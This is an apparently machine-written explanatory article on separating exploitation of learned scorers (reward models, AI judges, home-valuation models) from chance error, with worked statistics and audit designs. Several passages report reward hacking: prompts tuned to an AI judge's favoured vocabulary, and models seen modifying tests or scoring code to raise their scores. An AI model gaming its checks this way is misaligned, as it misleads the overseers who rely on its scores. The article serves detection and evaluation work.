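# How to tell exploitation of a learned scoring model from random error

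## What it means for a learned scorer to be gamed

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that estimates how good something is, such as an answer to a question or a used machine. People build one when measuring quality directly is slow or expensive, then act on its estimates, for example by keeping the highest-scoring answer or paying the estimated price. If the results disappoint, the user may have had bad luck, or the scorer may be wrong across the board. The scorer is being gamed if the people or programs supplying the inputs have shifted, knowingly or not, towards inputs on which it errs in their favour. It is important to distinguish these causes because adjusting every score will correct a general bias but do little against a supplier who adapts.

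Most of the research concerns reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as models that assign a number to a language model's output to indicate, for example, which response a user would likely prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The developer then trains a second model, the policy, to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Another way to use a reward model, best-of-N, requires no further training. It draws N candidate answers, scores them all and returns the one with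 the highest score. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades outputs, can replace the reward model in either policy training or best-of-N.

Valuation models do the same job for things with a price. An "iBuyer" is a company that uses one to buy homes, making a cash offer about 24 hours after the owner answers a few questions online. Zillow, one of the biggest, shut its iBuying unit in November 2021 and announced $569 million in write-downs, about $30,000 per home in its inventory (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor who had studied the business beforehand, gave other explanations. He said that owners of flawed houses are the most eager to accept an average price. Zillow had also moved into unusual houses, where valuation models are less accurate, and had begun bidding above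 its own model's estimates for ordinary ones. These are different failures, and the overbidding wasn't a model error. The article doesn't break down the $569 million by cause.

### Score, true value and error

The bookkeeping is simple:

score = true value + error

The true value is what the score should estimate, as shown by an outcome or a careful audit. A positive error means the scorer overrates the input. The gap is the average score minus the average true value among the selected inputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same sign, but Wang and colleagues subtract the score from the true value, so their "proxy gap" is negative when a response looks better than it is.

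Wahi also warns that the gap changes with the score's units and zero point. This isn't a problem for a price estimator, because its scores are already in money. But the Bradley–Terry recipe for reward models uses only differences between scores, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, so someone has to put the scores and the audited quality on one scale before a gap means anything.

In an invented example, a buyer relies on a learned scorer to value used machines. The machines on the market have a mean true value of 100 and a standard deviation of 8. The scorer's errors average zero over all machines and have a standard deviation of 6. The errors are independent of the true values, and both are normally distributed. The variances therefore add (64 + 36 = 100), so the scores have a standard deviation of 10. The scorer's reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences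 between machines, here 64/100, or 0.64.

### Five ways to lose about 5 per machine

Suppose this invented buyer pays exactly the score for each machine and finds, on reselling, that he has lost about 5 on each.

He may have had bad luck. Over four machines the average error has a standard deviation of 3, so an average loss of 5 or more happens by chance about one time in twenty. Over a hundred machines the standard deviation falls to 0.6, and this kind of chance error can no longer explain the loss. A general fall in prices between purchase and resale still could, because it affects every machine at once and doesn't average out. Barton attributes Zillow's losses to this kind of shared error.

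The scorer may instead have a constant bias, adding 5 to every machine's score. Wahi points out that a constant offset doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N with this scorer picks the same machine it would pick using the true values. The offset hurts only someone who, like this buyer, treats the score as an amount.

Choosing the highest score tends to select an overestimate, even when the scorer is unbiased. Suppose the buyer scores seven machines at a time and takes the one with the highest score. Some machines score high because they are good and others because the scorer overrates them by chance, and the winner is usually both good and overrated. The buyer overpays by 4.9 on average, although nobody has manipulated the scores. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

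The remaining two explanations are forms of adversarial selection. In informed acceptance, the buyer quotes on every machine, but each owner knows what the machine is worth and sells only if the quote is at least that much. Owners accept half the quotes, and on those the buyer overpays by 4.8 on average, even though the scorer is unbiased over the market as a whole.

The laboratory version is the acquiring-a-company game of Samuelson and Bazerman (1985), which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses. A seller knows a company's value, but the buyer does not. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer makes one bid, and the seller accepts if it is at least the company's value. In one design, values are uniformly distributed from 1.5 to 6, and the best bid is 3.00. A buyer who overlooks that acceptance signals a lower value will bid 3.56, and the experimental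 subjects bid even more. At a bid of 3.56, the companies sold have an average value of 2.53, compared with 3.75 for all companies. In another design, with values between 0.5 and 1, the same oversight makes buyers bid too little.

The evidence for learned valuation models comes from a simulation. In *Adverse selection in iBuyer business models*, Helgaker, Oust and Pollestad trained three such models on 80% of 84,905 Oslo apartment sales. They used the rest to compute the profits of a hypothetical iBuyer whose sellers accept overpriced bids more readily than underpriced ones, a pattern economists call adverse selection. It cut average profits heavily, and simple purchasing rules recovered one percentage point per apartment. The acceptance probabilities were assumptions, so the simulation estimates what informed acceptance would cost an iBuyer but doesn't show how often real owners behave this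 way. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, by Seru and three colleagues, links the exposure to speed, because a fast offer rests on a less accurate valuation and informed sellers profit from the inaccuracy.

Directed search changes the scorer's inputs. When the machine sellers notice that a coat of paint adds 5 to the score and nothing to the value, they start painting their machines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pricing model with the roles reversed, in which customers distort the features they report so that the seller's algorithm underestimates what they would pay. More data does not shrink this bias, because customers adapt their reports to the pricing rule. If the seller treats the reports as accurate, its losses grow at least in proportion to the number of customers. A seller who knows what distortion costs the customers, and accounts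 for it when setting prices, can limit the growth in losses to roughly the square root of that number.

Wahi reports a case in which an automatic process revised a prompt to raise an AI judge's scores. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's stated rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Precision at the actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

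### The criterion

A few dozen machines are too few to tell 4.8 from 4.9 or 5, so the size of the loss can't separate these explanations. It is more useful to ask whether the inputs or the closed deals would have been different if the scorer's errors had fallen elsewhere. Suppose the errors were just as large but fell on other machines, so that the scorer overvalued rusty machines, for example, and was unaffected by paint. If the loss came from luck or a general bias, the same machines would arrive and the same owners would sell. If it came from gaming, the painting would stop and a different set of owners would agree to sell.

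Sorting a fixed set of inputs by score is selection on noise, whoever does it. The score includes the error, so a change in the errors changes which inputs get picked. This alone doesn't count as gaming, because the criterion concerns which inputs are in the set and which deals go through *at a given score*.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The criterion here applies this test for goal-directed influence to one feature of the world, the location of a scorer's errors. An investigator can sometimes swap the scorer and see whether the inputs change, although nobody can rerun the past with different errors.

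The question doesn't mention intent, and most of the literature leaves it out too. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. This definition makes no reference to intent. It also covers only whether hacking is possible, so an investigator can't use it to tell whether hacking took place. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that reward hacking often reflects an agent optimising the objective exactly as specified. Wahi adds that the optimiser need not represent the scorer's weakness, since keeping whatever scores well is enough to make it concentrate on that weakness. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly holds that when AI systems cheat in evaluations, the evaluator's intent is what matters for the validity of the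 measurement. Intent may matter for blame or for a contract, but it doesn't change the buyer's loss.

### Three hard cases

In best-of-N sampling from a frozen generator, the generator's weights no longer change, so it produces the same candidates wherever the reward model's errors lie. Only their ranking depends on those errors. By the criterion, this is selection on noise, even when a larger N makes the results worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls that decline "inference-time reward hacking", which is a reasonable name for the symptom but covers a case in which nothing has adapted to the scorer. However, if the developer earlier trained the generator against this reward model, or against one that makes the same errors, the candidates already lean towards overrated answers, and the gaming took place during that training.

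**Reinforcement learning against a reward model.** If the reward model had overrated short answers instead of long ones, training would have produced a terse policy, so training is a directed search. The finished policy, however, would keep writing long answers even if someone replaced the reward model. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the same problem that the training process counts as an agent while the learned policy, in general, does not. An investigator should therefore ask whether the training run, rather than the finished policy, would have responded to different errors in the reward model. Even if it would have, that doesn't establish how much of the rise in score is error, since the policy may also have improved.

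*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and judged the models in its own experiments too weak to do this. Later models have done something similar. NIST cites observations from January 2025 by the evaluation group METR of models modifying tests or scoring code to get a higher score. This section's criterion is broader and also covers ordinary reward-model training.

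By the criterion, a seller who accepts only generous quotes is gaming the scorer, even though she alters nothing and may never have heard of it. She knows what her own machine is worth. Offered 104, she sells if it is worth 98 and keeps it if it is worth 109, so among machines with the same score, the overrated ones are sold. If the scorer's errors fell on different machines, different deals would close. By contrast, a seller who needs cash and takes any quote above 100, whatever his machine is worth, is only sorting by score, and the buyer's loss on him comes from selection on noise.

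### Goodhart's law

Many writers would call all of this Goodhart's law, originally the observation that a pattern found in data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four variants. They describe a "regulator" who has a goal but can act only on a metric. Here, the regulator is the scorer's user.

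*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. The metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for high values of the metric also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable for any inexact metric. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the metric is no worse a guide at high values than it was before. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond this irreducible error. That distinction is also useful to an investigator, who wants to know about the excess gap between metric and goal, the part that selection on noise does not predict.

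*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds, either because the model was too simple to capture it or because the world works differently there. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limits. This can happen without an adversary, so an excess gap does not prove gaming. But a party who steers inputs into such a region is gaming the scorer.

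*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn changes their grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example with reward models. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns length as a feature, and selecting by its score yields longer answers that are no better. This variant overlaps with the explanations above. Choosing long answers from a fixed set is selection on noise, while padding answers because padding scores well is directed search, even if the scorer's own user does the padding.

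*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals, and it covers both forms of adversarial selection. Directed search resembles their "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Their closest case to informed acceptance has the agent filter the options first, knowing which metric the regulator will apply afterwards, whereas the machine seller filters last, after the quote is made.

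The four variants exclude bad luck and uniform bias because neither depends on selection. An objection in the same forum post is that "adversarial" is very broad and, unlike the regressional and extremal variants, is based on agents instead of statistics. Manheim replied that failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination, and adversaries in the 2018 paper likewise act through the other three mechanisms. If that is right, a table of scores and true values may look much the same whether or not anyone was adapting to the scorer, so an investigator will also need to know where the inputs came from and who could turn a deal down.

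## Measuring true value and the scorer's noise

An investigator has to measure true value for at least a sample of inputs, even if doing so is slow or expensive, because the scorer's error can't be calculated without it. The investigator also needs to know how much of that error changes when the scorer runs again on the same input. Someone trying to exploit the scorer can't aim at this part, but can score an input several times and keep the highest result. The rest of the error repeats on every run. Some of it would also appear with a different scorer, so replacing the scorer or averaging several won't remove that shared error.

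### Where true values come from

The most direct measure of true value is the actual outcome. For the invented machine buyer, this is the resale price, and for a maths answer, it is whether the answer matches the known solution. Resale prices also vary with the market and the next customer's haggling, which are not errors by the scorer. The buyer also has resale prices only for the machines he bought. If he suspects that owners accept only his generous quotes, he also needs prices for the machines whose owners turned him down.

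An expert can inspect any machine, including one its owner kept, but experts disagree. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that two trained human raters, marking one set of English student essays over a five-point range, had a root-mean-square difference of 0.63 points, although their average marks were almost the same. An investigator can measure this noise by having two inspectors independently value some of the same machines. Half the variance of their differences is the noise variance of a single inspection. The inspectors shouldn't know the machines' scores, because that would pull their valuations towards the scores and hide some of the scorer's error.

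Other results, such as a breakdown in the first year, take longer to appear. They may be closer to what the buyer cares about, but the earliest ones come from an unrepresentative group, since machines that resell within a week are probably better than those still in the yard. Setting a fixed waiting period and counting every machine that has reached it is safer. A short wait may also mean measuring a proxy for the outcome of interest. US refugee resettlement agencies, for example, often record whether a refugee has a job after 90 days. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain that few measures of welfare are easy to track that early.

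### Drawing and reweighting an audit sample

Suppose the invented buyer has quoted on 1,000 machines and can afford 100 inspections. A simple random sample would include only about ten of the 100 highest-scoring machines, where overestimates are most common because selecting by score favours them. He can instead draw 40 at random from the top 100 and 60 at random from the other 900. Each machine in the top 100 then has a 40% chance of being inspected, and each of the others has a 1 in 15 chance.

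To describe all 1,000 machines, the buyer weights each inspected machine by one over its chance of inspection. The weights are 2.5 for the top group and 15 for the rest, so the 40 machines inspected in the top group represent 100 and the other 60 represent 900. The expected error is +6.3 in the top group and −0.7 in the rest. A plain average over the 100 inspections would be about 2.1, and the buyer might conclude that the scorer has a general bias. The weighted average is zero, which is correct.

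Oversampling halves the standard error of the top group's average error, from about 1.6 to 0.8, but slightly raises the standard error of the average for the whole market, from 0.60 to 0.66.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses it to estimate how a new decision rule would have performed from outcomes recorded under an old one. The method is unbiased if the selection probabilities are known and none is zero. If the buyer inspects only machines he has bought, no weight can make them represent the ones he didn't buy. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable, because a few inspections with enormous weights dominate it.

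The scorer can still help with the estimate. The buyer has scores for all 1,000 machines, so he can start from their average and use the inspections to correct it:

estimated mean true value = mean score of all N inputs − (1/N) × sum over audited inputs of (score − audited value) / (chance of audit)

The 2026 paper by Bastani and colleagues uses the general form of this formula. A bad scorer makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the correction comes from the audited values.

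### Why a second model is no substitute

A cheaper check than inspection would be to train another valuation model and see whether it agrees with the first. This kind of check is very common in published research. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to improve decisions and report the improvement. They narrowed 875 keyword matches to 55 papers, using a language model to screen titles and abstracts and then reading the remaining 111 in full. In 53 of the 55, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions of what would have happened, and in 35 the same model had chosen the decisions.

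Many of the 53 papers did not defend this. Twenty-five pointed to the model's accuracy, 19 to its stability when refitted on resampled data, and seven to its calibration, meaning its predictions match observed averages. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The survey covers a single journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But Bastani and colleagues also show mathematically that none of these defences is enough.

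In one of their constructions, the decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. If the peak is at 0.99, a straight line fitted to evenly spread data slopes upwards all the way. Its prediction is therefore highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit but the actual benefit is zero. The line still looks very accurate, because its mean squared error over all doses is only about 0.3% of the squared maximum. Fitting again to fresh data gives the same line and so the same false prediction.

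A more flexible model could fit the sudden drop, but flexible models need regularisation, which shrinks effects that the data barely cover. The second construction has two cities and a personal trait that improves outcomes equally in both. Nearly everyone in the historical data went to city B, so the data can't show whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B, and regularisation splits the credit evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly recommends city A to people low on the trait. It still predicts the historical data well because hardly anyone went to A. A model trained on a separate sample splits the credit the same way, so held-out data doesn't reveal the mistake.

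The three authors then simulated refugee placement, with 33,000 refugees for training, 1,000 to place and 43 locations. They generated the employment outcomes so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The method from one published proposal still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Re-evaluating the placements with models trained on resampled data didn't reliably remove the bias. It left the bias unchanged for one type of model, reduced it for another and nearly removed it for a third, but the third type did badly in other versions of the simulation.

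This result concerns the evaluation method, and Bastani and colleagues say it doesn't show that the published placement policies are ineffective. After they raised the problem privately, the team behind one of the proposals produced new estimates that don't depend on a model of outcomes. In the simulation, reweighted outcomes were unbiased but varied too much to be useful, because few refugees had happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. The machine buyer is in a better position because he can choose the inspection probabilities.

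The danger for him is that both valuation models learned from the same kind of past sales. If those sales included few rusty machines with fresh paint, both models may overvalue such machines, so their agreement would not be evidence that the price is right.

### Measuring repeat noise

Repeat noise is the only component that an investigator can measure without any true values. The buyer scores each machine twice with the same input and takes the difference. True value and fixed error are identical in both scores, so they cancel. The difference contains two independent draws of repeat noise, so its variance is twice the repeat-noise variance. In the example, the differences have a variance of 18, so the repeat noise has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. With a hundred machines scored twice, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 14% of the variance.

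Repeat scoring measures the scorer's noise only if the input and the scorer stay exactly the same. Rewriting the input tests something else, and changing the scorer can shift the scores. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the study's five version changes. The investigator should also check that the provider isn't returning stored answers, which would make the repeat noise look smaller than it is.

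### How far AI judges disagree with themselves

Much of the repeat noise in AI judges comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the judge picks each word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five repeat scores for each of 30 responses at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeats was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Sunkavalli ran the judges at 0.7 and attributes 38% to 100% of their repeat noise to this setting, depending on the judge.

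Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the scorer's noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges at temperature zero, ten times each, on identical inputs. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes occurred mostly in close calls. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at all, any two of its ten runs disagreed about 40% of the time. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause of the changes. Ayyagari treats the rates as lower bounds because the platform may have reused some stored answers.

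Judges that give numerical scores can be less consistent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the outputs, but for at least one output they were 25 points apart. The outputs were successive versions of 39 tables, and the same version or versions scored highest every time for only 16 tables. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent judge on a set of conversational questions gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These match rates show that repeat noise exists, but an investigator needs the variance of the differences, which also depends on how far apart the mismatched scores are.

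Averages over many inputs are much steadier than single scores, so a gap averaged over hundreds of inputs is safer evidence than a verdict on one of them. In Ayyagari's experiment, all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top three and the top five, though the two noisier Sonnet judges changed one of these sets in about half of the pairs of runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports repeat noise that is small compared with the full spread of models but about as large as the typical difference between neighbours in the ranking.

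A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. Twelve judges each scored 977 essays three times, and Sunkavalli split the variance of the scores into components. Repeat noise accounted for 7.8% of the variance, differences in overall strictness between judges for 16.7%, and judges' particular reactions to particular essays for 14.3%. Overall strictness is easy to correct. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from ten human-marked essays, reduced the typical error from 191 to 167 points out of 1,000. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160, because the rest of the error varies from essay to essay.

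### Separating shared error from the scorer's own

To split the fixed error into shared and scorer-specific parts, the buyer needs a second scorer and audited values for the same machines. He subtracts the audited value from each score to get two errors per machine, then computes their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Repeat noise and scorer-specific error are independent between the two scorers, so the covariance equals the variance of the shared error, which is 9 in the example. The first scorer's total error variance is 36, of which 9 is repeat noise and 9 is shared, leaving 18 that is specific to this scorer.

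The buyer needs the audit to separate true value from shared error. Without it, the buyer could compute only the covariance of the two scores, which is 73. True value contributes 64 of this and shared error contributes 9, but a market with a true-value variance of 73 and no shared error would produce exactly the same scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that adding any pattern to the true values and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Sunkavalli's breakdown has this limitation too, since an error that all twelve judges made on an essay would count as a real difference between essays.

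Afrin and Shihab also show that noise in an audit can look like error the scorers share. If the inspector overvalues a machine, both scorers appear to undervalue it. If the inspector's errors have a standard deviation of 4, the covariance rises from 9 to 25, and the buyer concludes that the scorers share far more error than they do. The buyer can correct this by using two inspectors and comparing the first scorer with one and the second scorer with the other. The covariance then returns to 9, provided the inspectors' errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors. Two inspectors who trained together may not meet that condition.

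The split determines what averaging can achieve. Running the same scorer again averages out only its repeat noise. Using different scorers with the same error structure also averages out their specific errors, but not what they share. These are the error variances in the example:

| Scores averaged | Same scorer, run again | Different scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 29.25 | 15.75 |
| 16 | 27.56 | 10.69 |
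| No limit | 27 | 9 |

Averaging four different scorers leaves the shared variance of 9 unchanged and cuts the other 27 to a quarter, or 6.75, for a total of 15.75. Adding more scorers can't bring the variance below 9. Disagreement among the scorers doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error moves all their scores together, so they can agree closely on a machine that they all overrate.

### How much error survives averaging

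A common summary is the effective number of scorers, which is the number of independent scorers whose average would be equally precise. For J scorers with an average error correlation of ρ, it is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). In the example, ρ is 9/36, or 0.25, so four scorers have an effective number of about 2.3, and the effective number stays below four however many scorers are added.

AI judges on a panel tend to make the same errors, so the panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 50 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of those cases may reflect mistakes in the reference labels, which would also count as errors by all nine judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds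 that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors. Using different families seems to help somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

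Those three studies concern right-or-wrong verdicts. Afrin and Shihab studied selection by the average score of several reward models, which give continuous scores. In one experiment, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than two. When the four models together chose one of 32 answers, the average overstatement was 0.80 for one generator, down from 1.19 with a single reward model, and 0.69 for another, down from 1.27, so roughly 55% to 65% of the overstatement remained. The quality lost by not picking the best answer fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

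However, that experiment measured true quality with another reward model, so these figures also include that model's errors. This is a serious problem on open-ended prompts. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such stand-ins for true quality, the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Their better-controlled experiment used maths problems with known answers and tested every combination of five reward models. Compared with single models, using all five reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) and raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not detectably select more correct answers than the plain average. The generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the results may not carry over to stronger generators.

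Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the error that a search could exploit. With 80 audited pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of the scores, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. An audit of practical size can estimate the average gap among the inputs it samples, but it can't rule out much larger errors elsewhere.

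## How large a gap selection on noise produces

Suppose the buyer audits the machines he picked for their high scores and finds they are worth less than their scores. The optimiser's curse alone would produce some gap, so he has to work out how large that gap would be before he suspects gaming.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Auction theorists call a version of it the winner's curse, and Bastani and colleagues (2025) note that it is a case of regression to the mean. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the example, the size of the gap can be calculated in two steps.

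### Deriving the expected gap

Take a single machine with a known score. Errors supply 36 of the 100 units of variance in the scores, so on average they account for 36% of a score's distance from the mean. A machine that scores 110 is overrated by 3.6 on average, and one that scores 90 is underrated by 3.6:

expected error at a given score = (1 − reliability) × (score − mean score)

The second step is to find how high the winning score will be. Let κ be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. The best of 16 scores then lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

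expected gap = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of scores × κ

In the example this is 0.36 × 10 × 1.77, or 6.4. The best of 16 machines scores 117.7 on average and is worth 111.3, with no adversary involved. Other batch sizes give other gaps:

| Machines per batch | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110.3 | 106.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 117.7 | 111.3 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 116.1 | 9.0 |
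| 1,000 | 132.4 | 120.7 | 11.7 |

A gap of 9.0 would be ordinary for the best of 100 machines but large for the best of 16. The winner's true value keeps rising as the batch grows, although it may not if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same growth with N in a simulation where all candidates were equally good. Reporting the best candidate's score on the same data used to select it inflated the score by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 with 50. The ratio of these two inflations is 2.7, which matches the ratio of the κ values for N = 50 and N = 3.

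The gap also depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated choosing the option with the highest estimate from a set of three. When all three had the same true value, the chosen option's true value was on average 0.85 below its estimate, in units of the estimates' standard deviation. The shortfall was 0.54 when the true values were separated by 1, and 0.21 when they were separated by 2, because the best option was then chosen 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these last two cases, but they corrected the figures in 2007 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation. The original figures are too low to use as a baseline and would make a gap caused by noise alone look excessive.

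Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. The buyer would treat a score of 117.7 as a value of 111.3 and pay no more than that. If his reliability figure is right, the adjustment removes the loss from selection on noise for any batch size. It doesn't protect him from sellers who adapt to the scorer.

### What re-scoring the winners should show

Before paying for any audits, the buyer can estimate part of the gap by scoring the winners again. If he uses the same scorer, its fixed error stays the same but the repeat noise is new. True value and fixed error together make up 91 of the 100 units of variance, so on average the winners keep 91% of their lead over the mean and score 116.1. A second scorer shares only the true value and the shared error with the first. Together these make up 73 units, so the winners should average 112.9 on the second scorer.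 Audits should give an average of 111.3. The gap of 6.4 therefore consists of 1.6 from repeat noise, 3.2 from error specific to the first scorer and 1.6 from shared error.

The buyer can predict the second scorer's score without knowing any true values, by running both scorers on a few hundred ordinary machines and fitting a line that predicts the second score from the first. In the example, the slope is 0.73.

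Geneticists make the same calculation. A genome-wide association study tests very many genetic variants for a link with a trait, such as height, and researchers then retest the significant ones in a new group of people. In *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) predicted the second result from the first for 1,652 variants in 100 studies. Accounting only for selection on chance, they predicted that 973 variants would replicate, but 726 did. When they added a term for error specific to each study, which corresponds to scorer-specific error here, the prediction fell to 762. Part of this improvement comes from estimating the extra term from the same pairs of results. The term also doesn't explain what made the studies differ.

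Now suppose that every seller starts painting, which adds 5 to the first scorer's scores and nothing to the value. The buyer still uses the noise estimates he made before the painting began. The best of 16 now scores 122.7, and the other measurements depend on whether paint affects the second scorer too:

| Measurement of the winners | Predicted from a score of 122.7 | Paint raises only the first scorer's scores | Paint raises both scorers' scores |
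|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer, run again | 120.6 | 121.1 | 121.1 |
| Second scorer | 116.5 | 112.9 | 117.9 |
| Audit | 114.5 | 111.3 | 111.3 |

A second scorer's result well below its predicted value suggests that the sellers exploited errors specific to the first scorer. If they exploited an error both scorers share, the second score will match or slightly exceed its prediction, and only the audit will reveal the shortfall. Running the first scorer again barely helps detect paint, but it can expose repeated submissions. If the winners' scores drop by much more than expected, someone may have submitted the same machines several times and kept the highest scores.

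The check works best when the second scorer shares few errors with the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured how often AI judges err together on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with known preferences. Leading commercial judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges, so switching to another company's best model would have helped very little. The average correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was 0.07. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate, and on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Gemini judges' errors were hardly more correlated than the open-weight judges'.

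When a score is an average over many test items, an investigator can re-score the winner on fresh items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for public leaderboards, which rank language models by average score on a set of tasks. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and re-scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average.

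They also developed a correction that needs no held-out half. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, re-ranks the models, and measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for the smaller sets, this reduced the error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the score of the two tied leaders by 0.9 points. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. This method measures only the luck of the task draw. It would not detect that a developer had tuned a model to the style of a benchmark, because the model would do well on both halves.

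### The excess-gap test

Once the buyer has audited some winners, he can test whether their gap is larger than selection predicts. For each audited machine he computes

remainder = (score − audited value) − 0.36 × (score − 100)

If the only problem is selection on noise, the remainder averages zero. Its variance is 36 × 64/100, or about 23, so its standard deviation is 4.8. The buyer doesn't need to know how many machines competed with each winner, because the winner's own score already reflects that. The test works for any rule that selects on the score alone, including a fixed cut-off.

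Suppose he audits 50 winners, each the best of a separate batch of 16, and finds a mean gap of 9.0. Selection on noise alone should produce a mean gap of 6.4, so the excess is 2.6. The standard error of that excess is 4.8/√50, or 0.68, which gives a z of 3.8. A z that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

Even at ordinary scores, the quotes that informed owners accept are higher on average than what their machines are worth. At a quote of 100, selection on noise would produce no gap, but the machines that informed owners sell for 100 are worth 96.2 on average.

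To have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 2 with a one-sided 5% test, the buyer needs about 36 audits:

number of audits = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 4.8 / 2)² ≈ 36

Halving the excess to 1 quadruples the number of audits needed to about 143. If the inspector's own errors have a standard deviation of 4, detecting an excess of 2 takes about 61 audits.

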